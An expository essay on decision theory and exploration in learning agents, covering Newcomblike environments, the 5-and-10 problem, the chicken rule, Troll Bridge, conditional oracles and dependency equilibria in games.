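Even in ordinary engineering, an action can have different results when an agent explores it than when the agent chooses it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving probably gets better results. Once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, other drivers may cut them off. Journeys then take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

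Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate each action's value and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The learners act in policy-dependent environments, where an action's reward can depend on the probabilities with which the learner chooses. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if no available action would do better than the ones it takes, given how the world responds to that policy. They prove that a learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost every time. If some other action were better, the learner would discover this by exploring and move away from the policy.

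The environments take their name from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Bell and colleagues' version, the payoffs are smaller and the predictor responds to the agent's probability q of taking only the opaque box. Taking only that box is worth 10q on average, and taking both is worth 10q + 5.

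Taking only the opaque box every time earns 10, while taking both every time earns 5. But for any given q, taking both earns 5 more. A learner that keeps exploring keeps observing this advantage, so it can settle only on taking both, which rules out the best policy. If the learner eventually stops exploring, the actions it still takes need only be equally good. Taking only the opaque box every time meets this weaker condition.

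Exploration can also fail to reveal a better policy when several policies are ratifiable. Suppose two players use the same policy and earn 2 each if both pick A, 1 each if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. If the learner picks B except when exploring, so does the other player. An exploratory A then almost always earns nothing, so the learner keeps picking B, although a policy of always picking A would earn twice as much.

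Some learners never settle. Suppose the traveler who has to avoid Death in Damascus or Aleppo faces a Death who predicts the traveler's probabilities but not the final choice. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average if survival is worth 10. A learner with ε at 0.02 always favors one city with probability 0.98. Death is then usually in that city, so going there earns 0.2 on average, while going to the other city earns 9.8. When the learner switches its preference, Death's prediction switches too, so the average reward stays at about 0.39. The learner may spend half its time in each city over the long run, but its reward stays low because Death can predict which city it favors at every moment.

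A softmax learner can do better because it gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimated values. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to give every action equal probability. Learning pushes a softmax agent away from that policy, and they proved that the agent's policy almost surely never settles.

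They suspect the same is true of a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities. A learner that always played rock would always draw, which is the best result a policy can get. But when it explored by playing paper, it would usually beat the opponent's rock, so it would come to prefer paper, then scissors, then rock again. Mixing evenly is ratifiable but averages −3. In simulations, epsilon-exploring learners kept cycling through the three moves, each cycle taking longer than the last.

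Value-based learning can still be useful in policy-dependent environments despite these results. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy, and some learners do find the best policy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their probabilities. An alternative is to estimate the values of whole policies instead of actions, though Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this is practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks the option with the best worst case across a set of hypotheses. The agent found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but so far the design covers only small problems with a single situation.

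### The chicken rule

Agents that reason by proof have a counterpart to exploration called the chicken rule: if the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action. Suppose an agent with this rule proved that it wouldn't take the 10. It would then take the 10, so it would have proved something false. If its logic is sound, this never happens, and the agent never has to act on the rule. The rule still prevents the agent from ruling out the 10 by proof, without the continuing monetary cost of epsilon-exploration.

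The rule also blocks the spurious proof that made the earlier agent take the 5. That proof had to show that the agent would take the 5 if it found a certain proof. With the chicken rule, it would first have to show that the rule doesn't make the agent take the 10 instead. That requires showing that the logic can't prove a particular statement, which amounts to showing that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

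Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* connects the chicken rule to exploration through four rules:

- If you can prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below ε, take it.
- With probability ε, take an action at random.

The second rule ensures that EDT never divides by zero. The third, which Garrabrant's repaired agent follows, extends this to actions so rare that the agent has little evidence about them. The last replaces the agent's own probabilities with an outside source of randomness.

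### The Troll Bridge

Demski then describes a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, that defeats agents with such rules. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays where it is. A troll blows up the bridge, which costs the agent 10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". In the version for an agent that uses probabilities, the agent is certain of everything it can prove and chooses as follows:

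1. If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses.
2. If it gives staying probability zero, it stays.
3. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The agent would be safe if it crossed because crossing looked better. But it never crosses, again because of Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

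1. Suppose P is provable. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it can't be because crossing looked better, so it must be because of the first rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So P is true if it is provable.
4. The agent can follow this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
5. The agent is now certain that crossing would cost it 10, and it stays.

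The size of the loss makes no difference. If an explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent would still give up the chance of gaining 10. It never weighs the risk that its logic is faulty, because it is certain that crossing would end badly.

One reader of *Troll Bridge* defends similar reasoning in an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe. That would require proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski accepts that staying is understandable for that agent but objects to its reasoning. A chess player considering an odd move should work out what would follow on the board, without assuming that anyone who played it must have gone mad and will play badly from then on. Otherwise, a player could reject a good move as insane merely because they never make it.

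An agent that explores at random will sometimes cross and see whether the bridge holds. But exploring also counts as a "dumb reason", so in this version the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, the result then depends on its starting beliefs. If it expects crossing to be good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If it expects crossing to be bad, it crosses only when exploring, loses 10 each time and never learns that a deliberate crossing is safe.

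A learner that also reasons logically can do worse. The argument from Löb's theorem still works, and exploration is a second reason the agent might cross a bridge it expects to blow up. Demski describes a logical-inductor agent that crosses safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. An earlier post, *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), questioned whether this proof works for logical inductors and suggested that some might be able to cross. Demski later accepted that an agent can avoid this problem by respecting logic a little loosely, but sees no principled reason for it to do so only in this case.

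*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair. Almost any method of exploring has some trigger that a troll can target. Agents learn what causes what by experimenting, so we shouldn't expect good results where something punishes experiments in particular. This is a good reply for ordinary learners, and Demski agrees that their behavior is reasonable. It is less convincing for the logical agent, which never crosses, whatever its starting beliefs and experience, although it could.

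Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because an agent without the chicken rule can fall for spurious proofs and an agent with it can't cross the bridge. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes escaping this by giving the agent separate estimates of what each action would bring about. These should normally match its conditional expectations, but the agent wouldn't calculate them from those expectations. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would then not automatically make crossing look bad, so step 2 of the argument would fail. Demski had not yet worked out how to construct such estimates.

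### Doors that an agent can't try safely

Exploration is safe only if the agent can recover from a bad result. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that an agent that must explore will eventually press a button that destroys the world, if one is available. With a 2% chance of pressing it at each choice, the agent is 99% likely to press it within 228 choices.

The button is easy to rule out because we know what it does. Demski's Scary Door problem concerns actions whose results the agent can learn only by taking a risk it can't undo. Suppose an agent earns 5 a day in a corridor and has 100 days left. Behind a door there is either a room where it would earn 10 a day or something that would destroy it. Staying earns 500, and opening the door on the first day earns 1,000 if the room is safe. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to danger expects 400 from opening the door, so it stays,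 and if the room is in fact safe, it never finds out. An agent that opens the door with probability 0.02 each day has an 87% chance of opening it within the 100 days, whatever is behind it.

An agent that follows its prior may therefore stay wrong forever, while one that explores enough to guarantee it will learn may be destroyed. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* summarizes a paper, co-written by Marcus Hutter, that makes this conflict precise. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance eventually matches the best possible in any environment it is in. To guarantee this, it has to keep testing possibilities that it considers unlikely. If the environment is even minimally difficult and dangerous, this much exploration destroys or incapacitates the agent with probability 1.

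A reader objects that people don't need to prepare for every possible world, since they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. The post's author agrees about physics but thinks that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent to give up knowledge or risk its own destruction. Following the prior doesn't settle how much to risk, because the answer depends on which prior the agent starts with, as it does for the dogmatic agent. The author advises letting a person or another trusted party do the exploring.

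*Musings on Exploration* is more hopeful. It suggests that agents explore only when they think an action is safe and expect to gain more from the information than they lose by exploring, as in the earlier example of an agent that tries right once and then adapts. Evidence from elsewhere can often reveal a trap. For example, smaller tests and modeling are enough to show that launching a nuclear arsenal is dangerous. But such evidence can't help if the dangerous world and the safe one look identical until the agent acts.

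A commenter on that post questions whether avoiding all traps is a sensible aim. Suppose one action leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and otherwise to hell, while another leads to each with probability 0.5. The first is clearly better. But if we describe the same choice as uncertainty about which of several fixed worlds the agent is in, it becomes a trap, because a wrong guess is permanent. On this view, we can ask at most that an agent choose well given its beliefs.

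### One decision or many

Decision theorists disagree about whether exploration belongs in a theory of rational choice. Critics call it a hack and say a good decision shouldn't depend on random mistakes. They also say an agent is naturally uncertain about its choice while it is still thinking, since it might find a good argument for any option. Defenders point out that most algorithms for repeated choices rely on trying options that look inferior, because an agent could otherwise underestimate an option forever.

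The critics answer that exploring early in a series of choices provides information for later ones. An agent that faces the 5-and-10 problem only once and explores with probability 0.02 has no later choice in which to use that information, so exploring only keeps a conditional probability well defined. That seems right for the agent itself, but its single decision may be part of a series for other agents. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that a powerful agent could simulate simpler versions of itself and learn from what happened when they explored.

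Learning from others' exploration can bring back the original difficulty. If the agent knows that it isn't exploring this time, and knows which action it takes when it isn't exploring, the other action again has probability zero. The agent could calculate its expectations from the beliefs it held before it learned that it isn't exploring, but then it would also ignore whatever else it has learned about the present case.

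*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that agents that can change their own programs will remove forced exploration, because by their own estimates they would do better without it. A reply to the post argues that an agent would keep forced exploration if it recognized that exploring was useful. An agent that relies on the chicken rule to compare its options has a particular reason to keep the rule, because it might not be able to reason about the alternatives otherwise.

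### Making exploration rarer and rarer

With a fixed ε, the agent keeps losing reward to exploration forever, so it can do better by exploring less as it learns more. Suppose it explores with probability 1/n in round n. This probability goes to zero, but the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit, so the agent never stops exploring for good. On average, it explores about 7 times in the first 1,000 rounds and 14 times in the first million.

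This schedule can still miss special cases. Suppose the 10-dollar bill behaves differently in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring in those rounds add up to only 1, and the agent has a 29% chance of never exploring in any of them. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) describes a scheme of Garrabrant's that avoids this. The scheme gives a positive weight to every set of rounds that a program can recognize efficiently, and the weights add up to 1. In the kth round belonging to a set, the agent explores with a probability of at least that set's weight divided by k. The agent never stops exploring in any such set, but its overall rate of exploration goes to zero.

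The guarantee can take extremely long to have any effect. If a set has a weight of 0.001 and gets no help from other sets, the agent needs about 10⁴³⁴ of its rounds before it can expect to have explored once. *A Difficulty with Density Zero Exploration* (2018) describes another problem, which arises when results arrive late. A logical inductor has to learn that exploration will keep happening, which requires a trader to profit from bets about it. While the trader waits for results, its possible debts may grow without limit. If it limits its bets to avoid this, it may never earn enough to influence the market. The post's author later decided that this problem mattered less than it had seemed, because prompt feedback on some of the rounds is enough.

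Making exploration rarer doesn't make irreversible actions safe. If an agent presses a destructive button with probability 1/n in each round n from the second onward, its chance of surviving N rounds is exactly 1/N, which goes to zero as N grows. If it presses with probability 1/n² instead, it has a 50% chance of never pressing the button. But if the button is harmless and would have brought a large reward, the agent is equally likely never to find out.

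## Conditional oracles: building the limit into evidential decision theory

A tremble gives an untried action a value once we know how the agent otherwise behaves. An agent that knows its own program has to work out its behavior and the values of its actions together, because each depends on the other. Jessica Taylor proposed doing this with a conditional oracle, an idealized device that determines which of two conditional probabilities is larger, including probabilities about the agents that use it. COEDT is evidential decision theory (EDT) with such an oracle.

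### Programs that ask about themselves

Conditional oracles build on an earlier device for programs that predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second if they differ. If two programs play and each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

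Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this loop with a device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?" The program in question may use the same device. A reflective oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

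The third rule deals with paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, so the rules allow a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for all programs that are certain to finish and output 0 or 1.

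The oracle can be used to build agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT). In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the 10 has utility 1 and the 5 has utility 0.5. The agent's model of the world gives the payoff that would result if each choice replaced the agent's real output. A small program then outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, which is above 1/2 because the 10 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes the 10, without ever having to condition on its own choice.

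### A trap that the rules allow

An EDT agent has to ask a different question, which is whether it does better conditional on taking the 10 or conditional on taking the 5. Taylor simplifies the payoffs so that the agent wins if it takes the 10 and loses if it takes the 5. To avoid dividing by zero, we can have the oracle compare two products instead of two ratios:

P(win and take the 10) × P(take the 5), and P(win and take the 5) × P(take the 10)

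When both actions have positive probability, the first product is larger exactly when winning is more likely given the 10 than given the 5. If the agent takes the 10 with probability x, the first product is x(1 − x) and the second is 0, because the agent never wins with the 5.

| Probability of taking the 10 (x) | First product | Second product | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
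| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0 | The 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | The 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0 | The 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Either |

The agent takes whichever bill the oracle names. In the three middle rows, the correct answer would make the agent take the 10 every time, which contradicts the value of x, so only the first and last rows are consistent. In the last row, the agent always takes the 10. In the first, the oracle always answers "the 5", so the agent always takes the 5. The rules allow this answer because both products are 0.

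This freedom is harmless for pure prediction. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) allows arbitrary predictions after any sequence of events that has probability zero, because these predictions don't change the probability of anything that can happen. But an agent that uses them to choose an action can end up in the first row.

### Taylor's construction

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* starts with a finite list of programs, each of which always finishes and outputs 0 or 1. A conditional oracle takes four programs from the list, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂. It answers 1 if m₁ is more likely to output 1, given that n₁ does, than m₂ is, given that n₂ does. Otherwise it answers 0.

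Each oracle is a fixed table of answers. Three programs are enough for the 5-and-10 problem. They indicate whether the agent wins, whether it takes the 10 and whether it takes the 5. This gives 3⁴ = 81 possible questions, and therefore 2⁸¹ possible tables.

The randomness comes from drawing one table from a probability distribution, and every program consults that table. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* had already used such distributions for questions without conditions.

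The next definition expresses what it means for one distribution to answer correctly about another. Let Q and Q′ be distributions over tables. Q weakly leads to Q′ if the following holds for every four programs. Whenever

P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) × P(n₂ = 1) > P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) × P(n₁ = 1)

with all the probabilities calculated under Q, a table drawn from Q′ answers 1 with probability 1. If the inequality points the other way, the table answers 0 with probability 1. If the two sides are equal, any answer will do.

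A distribution that always answers "the 5" weakly leads to itself, so this definition still allows the trap. Taylor removes it in three steps:

1. Call a distribution fully mixed if it gives every possible table a positive probability. Some tables make the agent take the 5 and others make it take the 10, so under a fully mixed distribution both actions have positive probability.
2. Extend the definition to other distributions by taking limits. Suppose some fully mixed distributions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on approach Q. Suppose each of them weakly leads to a distribution in a second sequence, and the second sequence approaches Q′. Then Q leads to Q′. If Q leads to several distributions in this way, it also leads to any mixture of them.
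3. Call a distribution reflective if it leads to itself.

The distributions in the first sequence don't have to be consistent themselves, which matters for the 5-and-10 problem. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a 2015 workshop that Taylor attended, had earlier defined an evidential equilibrium as one in which every outcome has positive probability, or a limit of such equilibria. Under that definition, the problem would have no equilibrium, because the middle rows of the table are all inconsistent. A note in the report says the definition seems wrong and suggests using a sequence of slightly altered games instead, as in trembling-hand equilibrium.

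### Why a reflective distribution exists

A definition this strict might have nothing that satisfies it. Taylor rules this out with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns rules that assign a set of points to each point of a region. If the region is closed, bounded and convex, some point belongs to its own set, provided that the rule meets three conditions. Here each point is a distribution over tables, and its set contains all the distributions it leads to. The conditions hold for the following reasons:

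- **No set is empty.** Take any Q and mix in a little of a fully mixed distribution, then less and less. Each mixture weakly leads to something, because it places at most one demand on the answer to each question, and demands about different questions can't conflict. There are finitely many tables, so some subsequence of these correct answers has a limit, and Q leads to it.
- **Every set is convex.** This means that it contains all the mixtures of its members, and Taylor included the mixtures in the definition for this purpose.
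- **The sets survive limits.** If a sequence of distributions approaches Q, and distributions they lead to approach Q′, then Q leads to Q′. Taylor's definition guarantees this before the mixtures are added. Adding them does no harm, because a limit of mixtures is a mixture of limits as long as each mixture has a bounded number of parts.

Some distribution therefore leads to itself. The proof doesn't show how to find it, and there may be more than one.

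### Why COEDT takes the 10

Suppose Q is a reflective distribution for the 5-and-10 problem. The proof that the agent takes the 10 is short:

1. Since Q leads to itself, it is a limit of correct answers about fully mixed distributions, or a mixture of such limits.
2. Under any fully mixed distribution, the agent takes each bill with positive probability. It wins with probability 1 given the 10 and with probability 0 given the 5.
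3. Every correct answer about a fully mixed distribution is therefore "the 10", with probability 1.
4. Limits and mixtures of such answers are also "the 10" with probability 1, so Q always answers "the 10" and the agent takes it.

The table shows the same thing. If x is 0.999, the correct answer moves it to 1, a change of 0.001. The change shrinks as x approaches 1, so values of x near 1, where the agent almost always takes the 10, are almost consistent. If x is 0.001, the correct answer also moves it to 1, a change of 0.999. As with trembles, the belief that the 10 is worthless can persist only if the agent has no chance of taking it.

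Taylor compares this with Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium. A COEDT agent evaluates taking the 5 by using nearby situations in which the oracle is slightly wrong and the agent takes the 5 with a tiny probability. A CDT agent that always takes the 10 must instead suppose that something overrides its program. In a deterministic world, that would violate a physical law, and Taylor notes that the violation could have other important effects.

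The oracle can't support the chicken rule, because the agent would have to ask whether its probability of taking the 10 is exactly zero. If the probability is zero, the rule makes the agent take the 10, so it isn't zero. If it is above zero, a correct answer stops the agent from taking the 10, so it is zero. Random answers helped with the threshold of 1/2, but they can't help here because no probability makes both answers acceptable.

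### When the agent passes the choice on

Taylor's oracle compares two options at a time, so an agent with three options has to split its choice between two smaller agents. The first takes one option or passes, and the second chooses between the remaining two. Taylor proved that this split works for a problem with bills of 5, 10 and 15, but later found a similar problem in which it can fail.

Suppose the first agent can stop, which is worth 0, or pass. The second agent picks either 1/2 or 1. Its program produces an output even if the first agent stops, but the world then ignores it. For a small ε, let the probabilities be:

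| First agent | Second agent | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Picks 1/2 | Nearly 1 | 1/2 |
| Stops | Picks 1 | ε | 0 |
| Passes | Picks 1 | ε² | 1 |
| Stops | Picks 1/2 | ε² | 0 |

Conditional on the second agent picking 1, the expected payoff is

(ε × 0 + ε² × 1) / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε)

With ε at 0.01, this is about 0.01, and it goes to 0 as ε does. The expected payoff from picking 1/2 approaches 1/2, so the second agent picks 1/2. The first agent expects about 1/2 from passing and nothing from stopping, so it passes. Both agents' answers stay correct as ε goes to 0, so the outcome is reflective. The pair earns 1/2 when it could have earned 1, although both agents want the same thing.

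The second agent believes that if it picked 1, the first agent would probably have stopped. The first agent has no reason to stop, and in the limit it never does. The belief works like the shop owner's threat of a price war, except that here nobody wants to threaten anyone.

As with the cosmic ray, the result depends on how quickly the mistakes become rare. If we swap ε and ε² in the second and third rows, picking 1 is worth 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1. The second agent then picks 1, so the best outcome is reflective too. The definition allows both outcomes and doesn't favor the best one. The bad outcome also requires the two agents' mistakes to be correlated. If the first agent were equally likely to stop whatever the second picked, picking 1 would always be twice as good as picking 1/2. But the agents' mistakes can be correlated because both consult the same table, and this also matters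 in games between separate agents.

The order of the options affects the result. Suppose the first agent can take 1/2 or pass, and the second chooses between 0 and 1. Whatever the first agent does, the payoff is at least 1/2 if the second picks 1 and at most 1/2 if it picks 0, so no pattern of mistakes can make 0 look better than 1.

Taylor suggests repairing the three-option case with an oracle that can give more than two answers, so that the agent doesn't have to split its choice into successive steps. This wouldn't help when the choices are actually sequential or when several agents share a goal, and Taylor considers the problem serious in those cases. The construction guarantees that every action has a conditional value, but it doesn't require other agents, or the same agent later, to behave sensibly when the condition holds.

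### Reasoning and trial

Abram Demski argues that if every solution to the 5-and-10 problem required exploration, an agent would have to risk opening scary doors to reliably pick up 10-dollar bills. A COEDT agent can leave the doors closed and still take the 10. Demski concludes from this that an agent can solve some problems by reasoning alone but needs trial and error for others.

This is correct for the problem Taylor defines, because the agent has a complete program for the world. The program specifies that the 10 pays more, so the oracle only has to keep the agent's certainty about its own choice from hiding this. The two kinds of problem therefore differ in what the agent knows. COEDT doesn't help the earlier agent, which valued the 10 at 4 because it doubted the payoff. That agent faces a version of the scary door problem in which the feared loss is small.

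Demski also suggests that exploration hasn't entirely disappeared. One can think of a COEDT agent as learning from an infinite series of agents that explore less and less. None of them is a COEDT agent, and Demski suspects that someone could use this difference to construct a problem in which COEDT goes wrong. Taylor's post left open whether a version of the Troll Bridge would defeat COEDT, and how to combine the method with logical inductors, whose users don't know all the consequences of the world's program.

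### When CDT and EDT agree

Demski also uses limits to argue that CDT and EDT should often give the same answer. In this argument an agent first settles on a probability for each action, and then one action happens. The two theories differ only if the action is evidence about something that the agent doesn't already know and that the action doesn't cause. Demski's assumptions are meant to exclude this:

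1. Both theories get the same description of the problem, and its causes and probabilities fit together.
2. Every action has a positive probability, or a value that is the limit of cases in which it has one.
3. The agent knows the probabilities with which it will act.
4. Nothing except those probabilities influences which action happens.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the argument. Suppose the agent will toss a fair coin to decide whether to take only the opaque box or both boxes. The predictor knows about the coin but can't foresee how it will land, and puts the million dollars in the opaque box with probability 1/2. The agent knows all this, so the result of the toss gives it no evidence about what the box contains. EDT and CDT therefore value taking only the opaque box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

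If the predictor instead foresees the toss with 99% accuracy, EDT assigns $990,000 to taking only the opaque box and $11,000 to taking both, while CDT's values stay at $500,000 and $501,000. The fourth assumption fails here because whatever allowed the predictor to foresee the toss also influenced the action.

Taylor's theorem supports the third assumption by showing that an agent can have accurate beliefs about its own choice without contradiction. The fourth is the weakest, and Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, calls it the hardest to accept. Demski defends it by arguing that an agent learns what causes what by experimenting. If the contents of the box always match the coin, an experimenter will conclude that the coin controls the box. With that causal model, CDT gives the same answer as EDT.

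One objection is that two distant copies of a deterministic program that receive the same information will always act alike, but they can't each cause the other's action. Demski replies that an agent should think of itself as controlling its exact copy, because a single logical fact determines both outputs. This reply is harder to apply to agents whose choices are linked but not identical.

Demski also argues for agreement from the principle that experience shouldn't be able to systematically correct an agent's expectations. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its coin first. The agent always gets 0, but would have won 1 if it had shown the other side and the opponent's coin had stayed the same. A CDT agent that assumes the opponent's coin would stay the same comes to expect 1/2 from each side, so it keeps playing even if it could earn 1/4 by declining. An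 EDT agent expects 0 from playing and declines. If the CDT agent corrected its expectations to match its results, it would decline too.

Demski acknowledges that the principle does not apply to actions the agent never takes. In XOR Blackmail, a reliable predictor sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has already struck, or the recipient will pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there was no disaster. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't undo a disaster. Each agent correctly predicts the result of the action it takes. They disagree about what would follow if the EDT agent refused or the CDT agent paid, but neither agent ever does so, and no experience or settled bet shows either of them to be wrong.

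The second assumption would remove this gap by requiring CDT, like COEDT, to take its values from agents that sometimes try each action. Demski sees this as a natural extension of the trembling hand but gives no independent reason why a CDT agent must accept it. So for untried actions, the argument assumes much of the agreement it is meant to establish.

### Approximating an oracle

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one. An earlier proof showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches each of the oracle's answer probabilities, though the program never indicates how close it has come. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to programs with more than two possible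 outputs, and to the strict rule that an oracle may answer at random only when the probability equals the threshold. Limit-computability is surprising because the original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for computing one.

These theorems show only that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and they apply to ordinary reflective oracles rather than conditional ones. Taylor defined conditional oracles only for a finite list of programs and left open whether the construction works for an infinite list.

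*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) handles probability zero differently. Its agent follows a form of EDT and uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions along with everything else. The agent's prior gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero, even if it reads its own source code.

The agent can still be wrong about what it would do after an untried action. Wyeth illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put is worth 5 and drowning is worth −100. If the agent thinks there is more than about a 4.5% chance that it would sink, it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum. As in Taylor's problem with two agents, a mistaken belief about a later choice leads to a worse earlier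 choice.

Wyeth tried to prove that the agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing in the same way, but has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take.

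## Limits in games: when the agents' mistakes are linked

In a game, the value that a COEDT agent gives an untried action depends on what the other players do in the nearby cases where it takes that action. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both players are certain to cooperate. Here are two patterns of trembles, or slips, that give defecting a value as ε goes to zero:

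| Outcome | Linked slips | Separate slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Both defect | ε | ε² |
| Only Ann defects | ε² | ε |
| Only Ben defects | ε² | ε |

With linked slips, Ann's expected payoff conditional on defecting is (ε × 1 + ε² × 3) / (ε + ε²), which approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. With separate slips, it is (ε² × 1 + ε × 3) / (ε² + ε), which approaches 3. Cooperating gives her 2 in both limits, so defecting looks worse than cooperating with linked slips and better with separate ones. Ann and Ben are certain to cooperate in both limits, so nobody can tell from their behavior which column is right.

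In Selten's trembling-hand model, each player errs independently. Defecting is then worth 3 − 2ε, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

With these payoffs, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and the other player's cooperation always adds 2. If Ann conditions on her own action, she therefore does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when Ben's probability of cooperating is higher by at least 1/2 given that she cooperates than given that she defects. When both are certain to cooperate, this requires at least half of Ann's slips to coincide with Ben's.

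### Dependency equilibria

Wolfgang Spohn introduced dependency equilibria in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action holds the other players' behavior fixed. In a dependency equilibrium, the player considers how the others are likely to act given each action the player could take. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) describe the players' actions as influencing each other in a loop that a standard model would represent as a common cause.

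The definition starts with a joint probability distribution over the outcomes. Meulemans and colleagues restate it as follows:

1. Take a sequence of distributions that give every outcome a positive probability and approach the chosen distribution.
2. Define each action's conditional probabilities as the limits of those in the sequence. This gives a value even to actions with probability zero.
3. The chosen distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff.

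As in sequential equilibrium, an outcome qualifies if some suitable sequence exists. Mutual cooperation qualifies because slips can be linked, and it would not qualify if they had to be separate. Mutual defection also qualifies, because with separate slips a player who cooperates by mistake usually does so alone and gets 0.

The players can also mix their actions. Suppose they both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each defects alone with probability 1/8. If Ann cooperates, Ben also cooperates with probability 3/4, so her expected payoff is 1.5. If she defects, Ben cooperates with probability 1/4, and her expected payoff is again 1.5.

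### Games between COEDT agents

Suppose COEDT agents play a game, and the distribution over outcomes gives every outcome positive probability. Each player must then be indifferent between all its moves, because if one move had a higher conditional payoff than another, a correct oracle would always name the better move, and the player would never make the worse one. Conversely, if every player is indifferent under such a distribution, the oracle's rules allow any answers, including random ones that produce that distribution.

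A dependency equilibrium in which every outcome has positive probability meets the same condition, because all the moves must tie for best. The two definitions therefore agree exactly when every outcome has positive probability. They also agree in the simplest cases with zero probabilities, as two more games show.

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Suppose a driver who swerves gets 4, and one who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. In Stag Hunt, a hunter who goes after a hare always gets 1, and one who goes after a stag gets 2 if the other does the same and 0 otherwise. The table shows which outcomes COEDT players can be certain of, and what this requires of their slips:

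| Certain outcome | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | At least half of each player's slips coincide with the other's |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both defect | At most half coincide |
| Prisoner's dilemma: one defects | Impossible |
| Chicken: both swerve | At least a fifth coincide |
| Chicken: one swerves | At most four-fifths of the swerving driver's slips coincide with the other's |
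| Chicken: both go straight | Impossible |
| Stag Hunt: both hunt the stag | None |
| Stag Hunt: both hunt hares | At most half coincide |
| Stag Hunt: one hunts the stag | Impossible |

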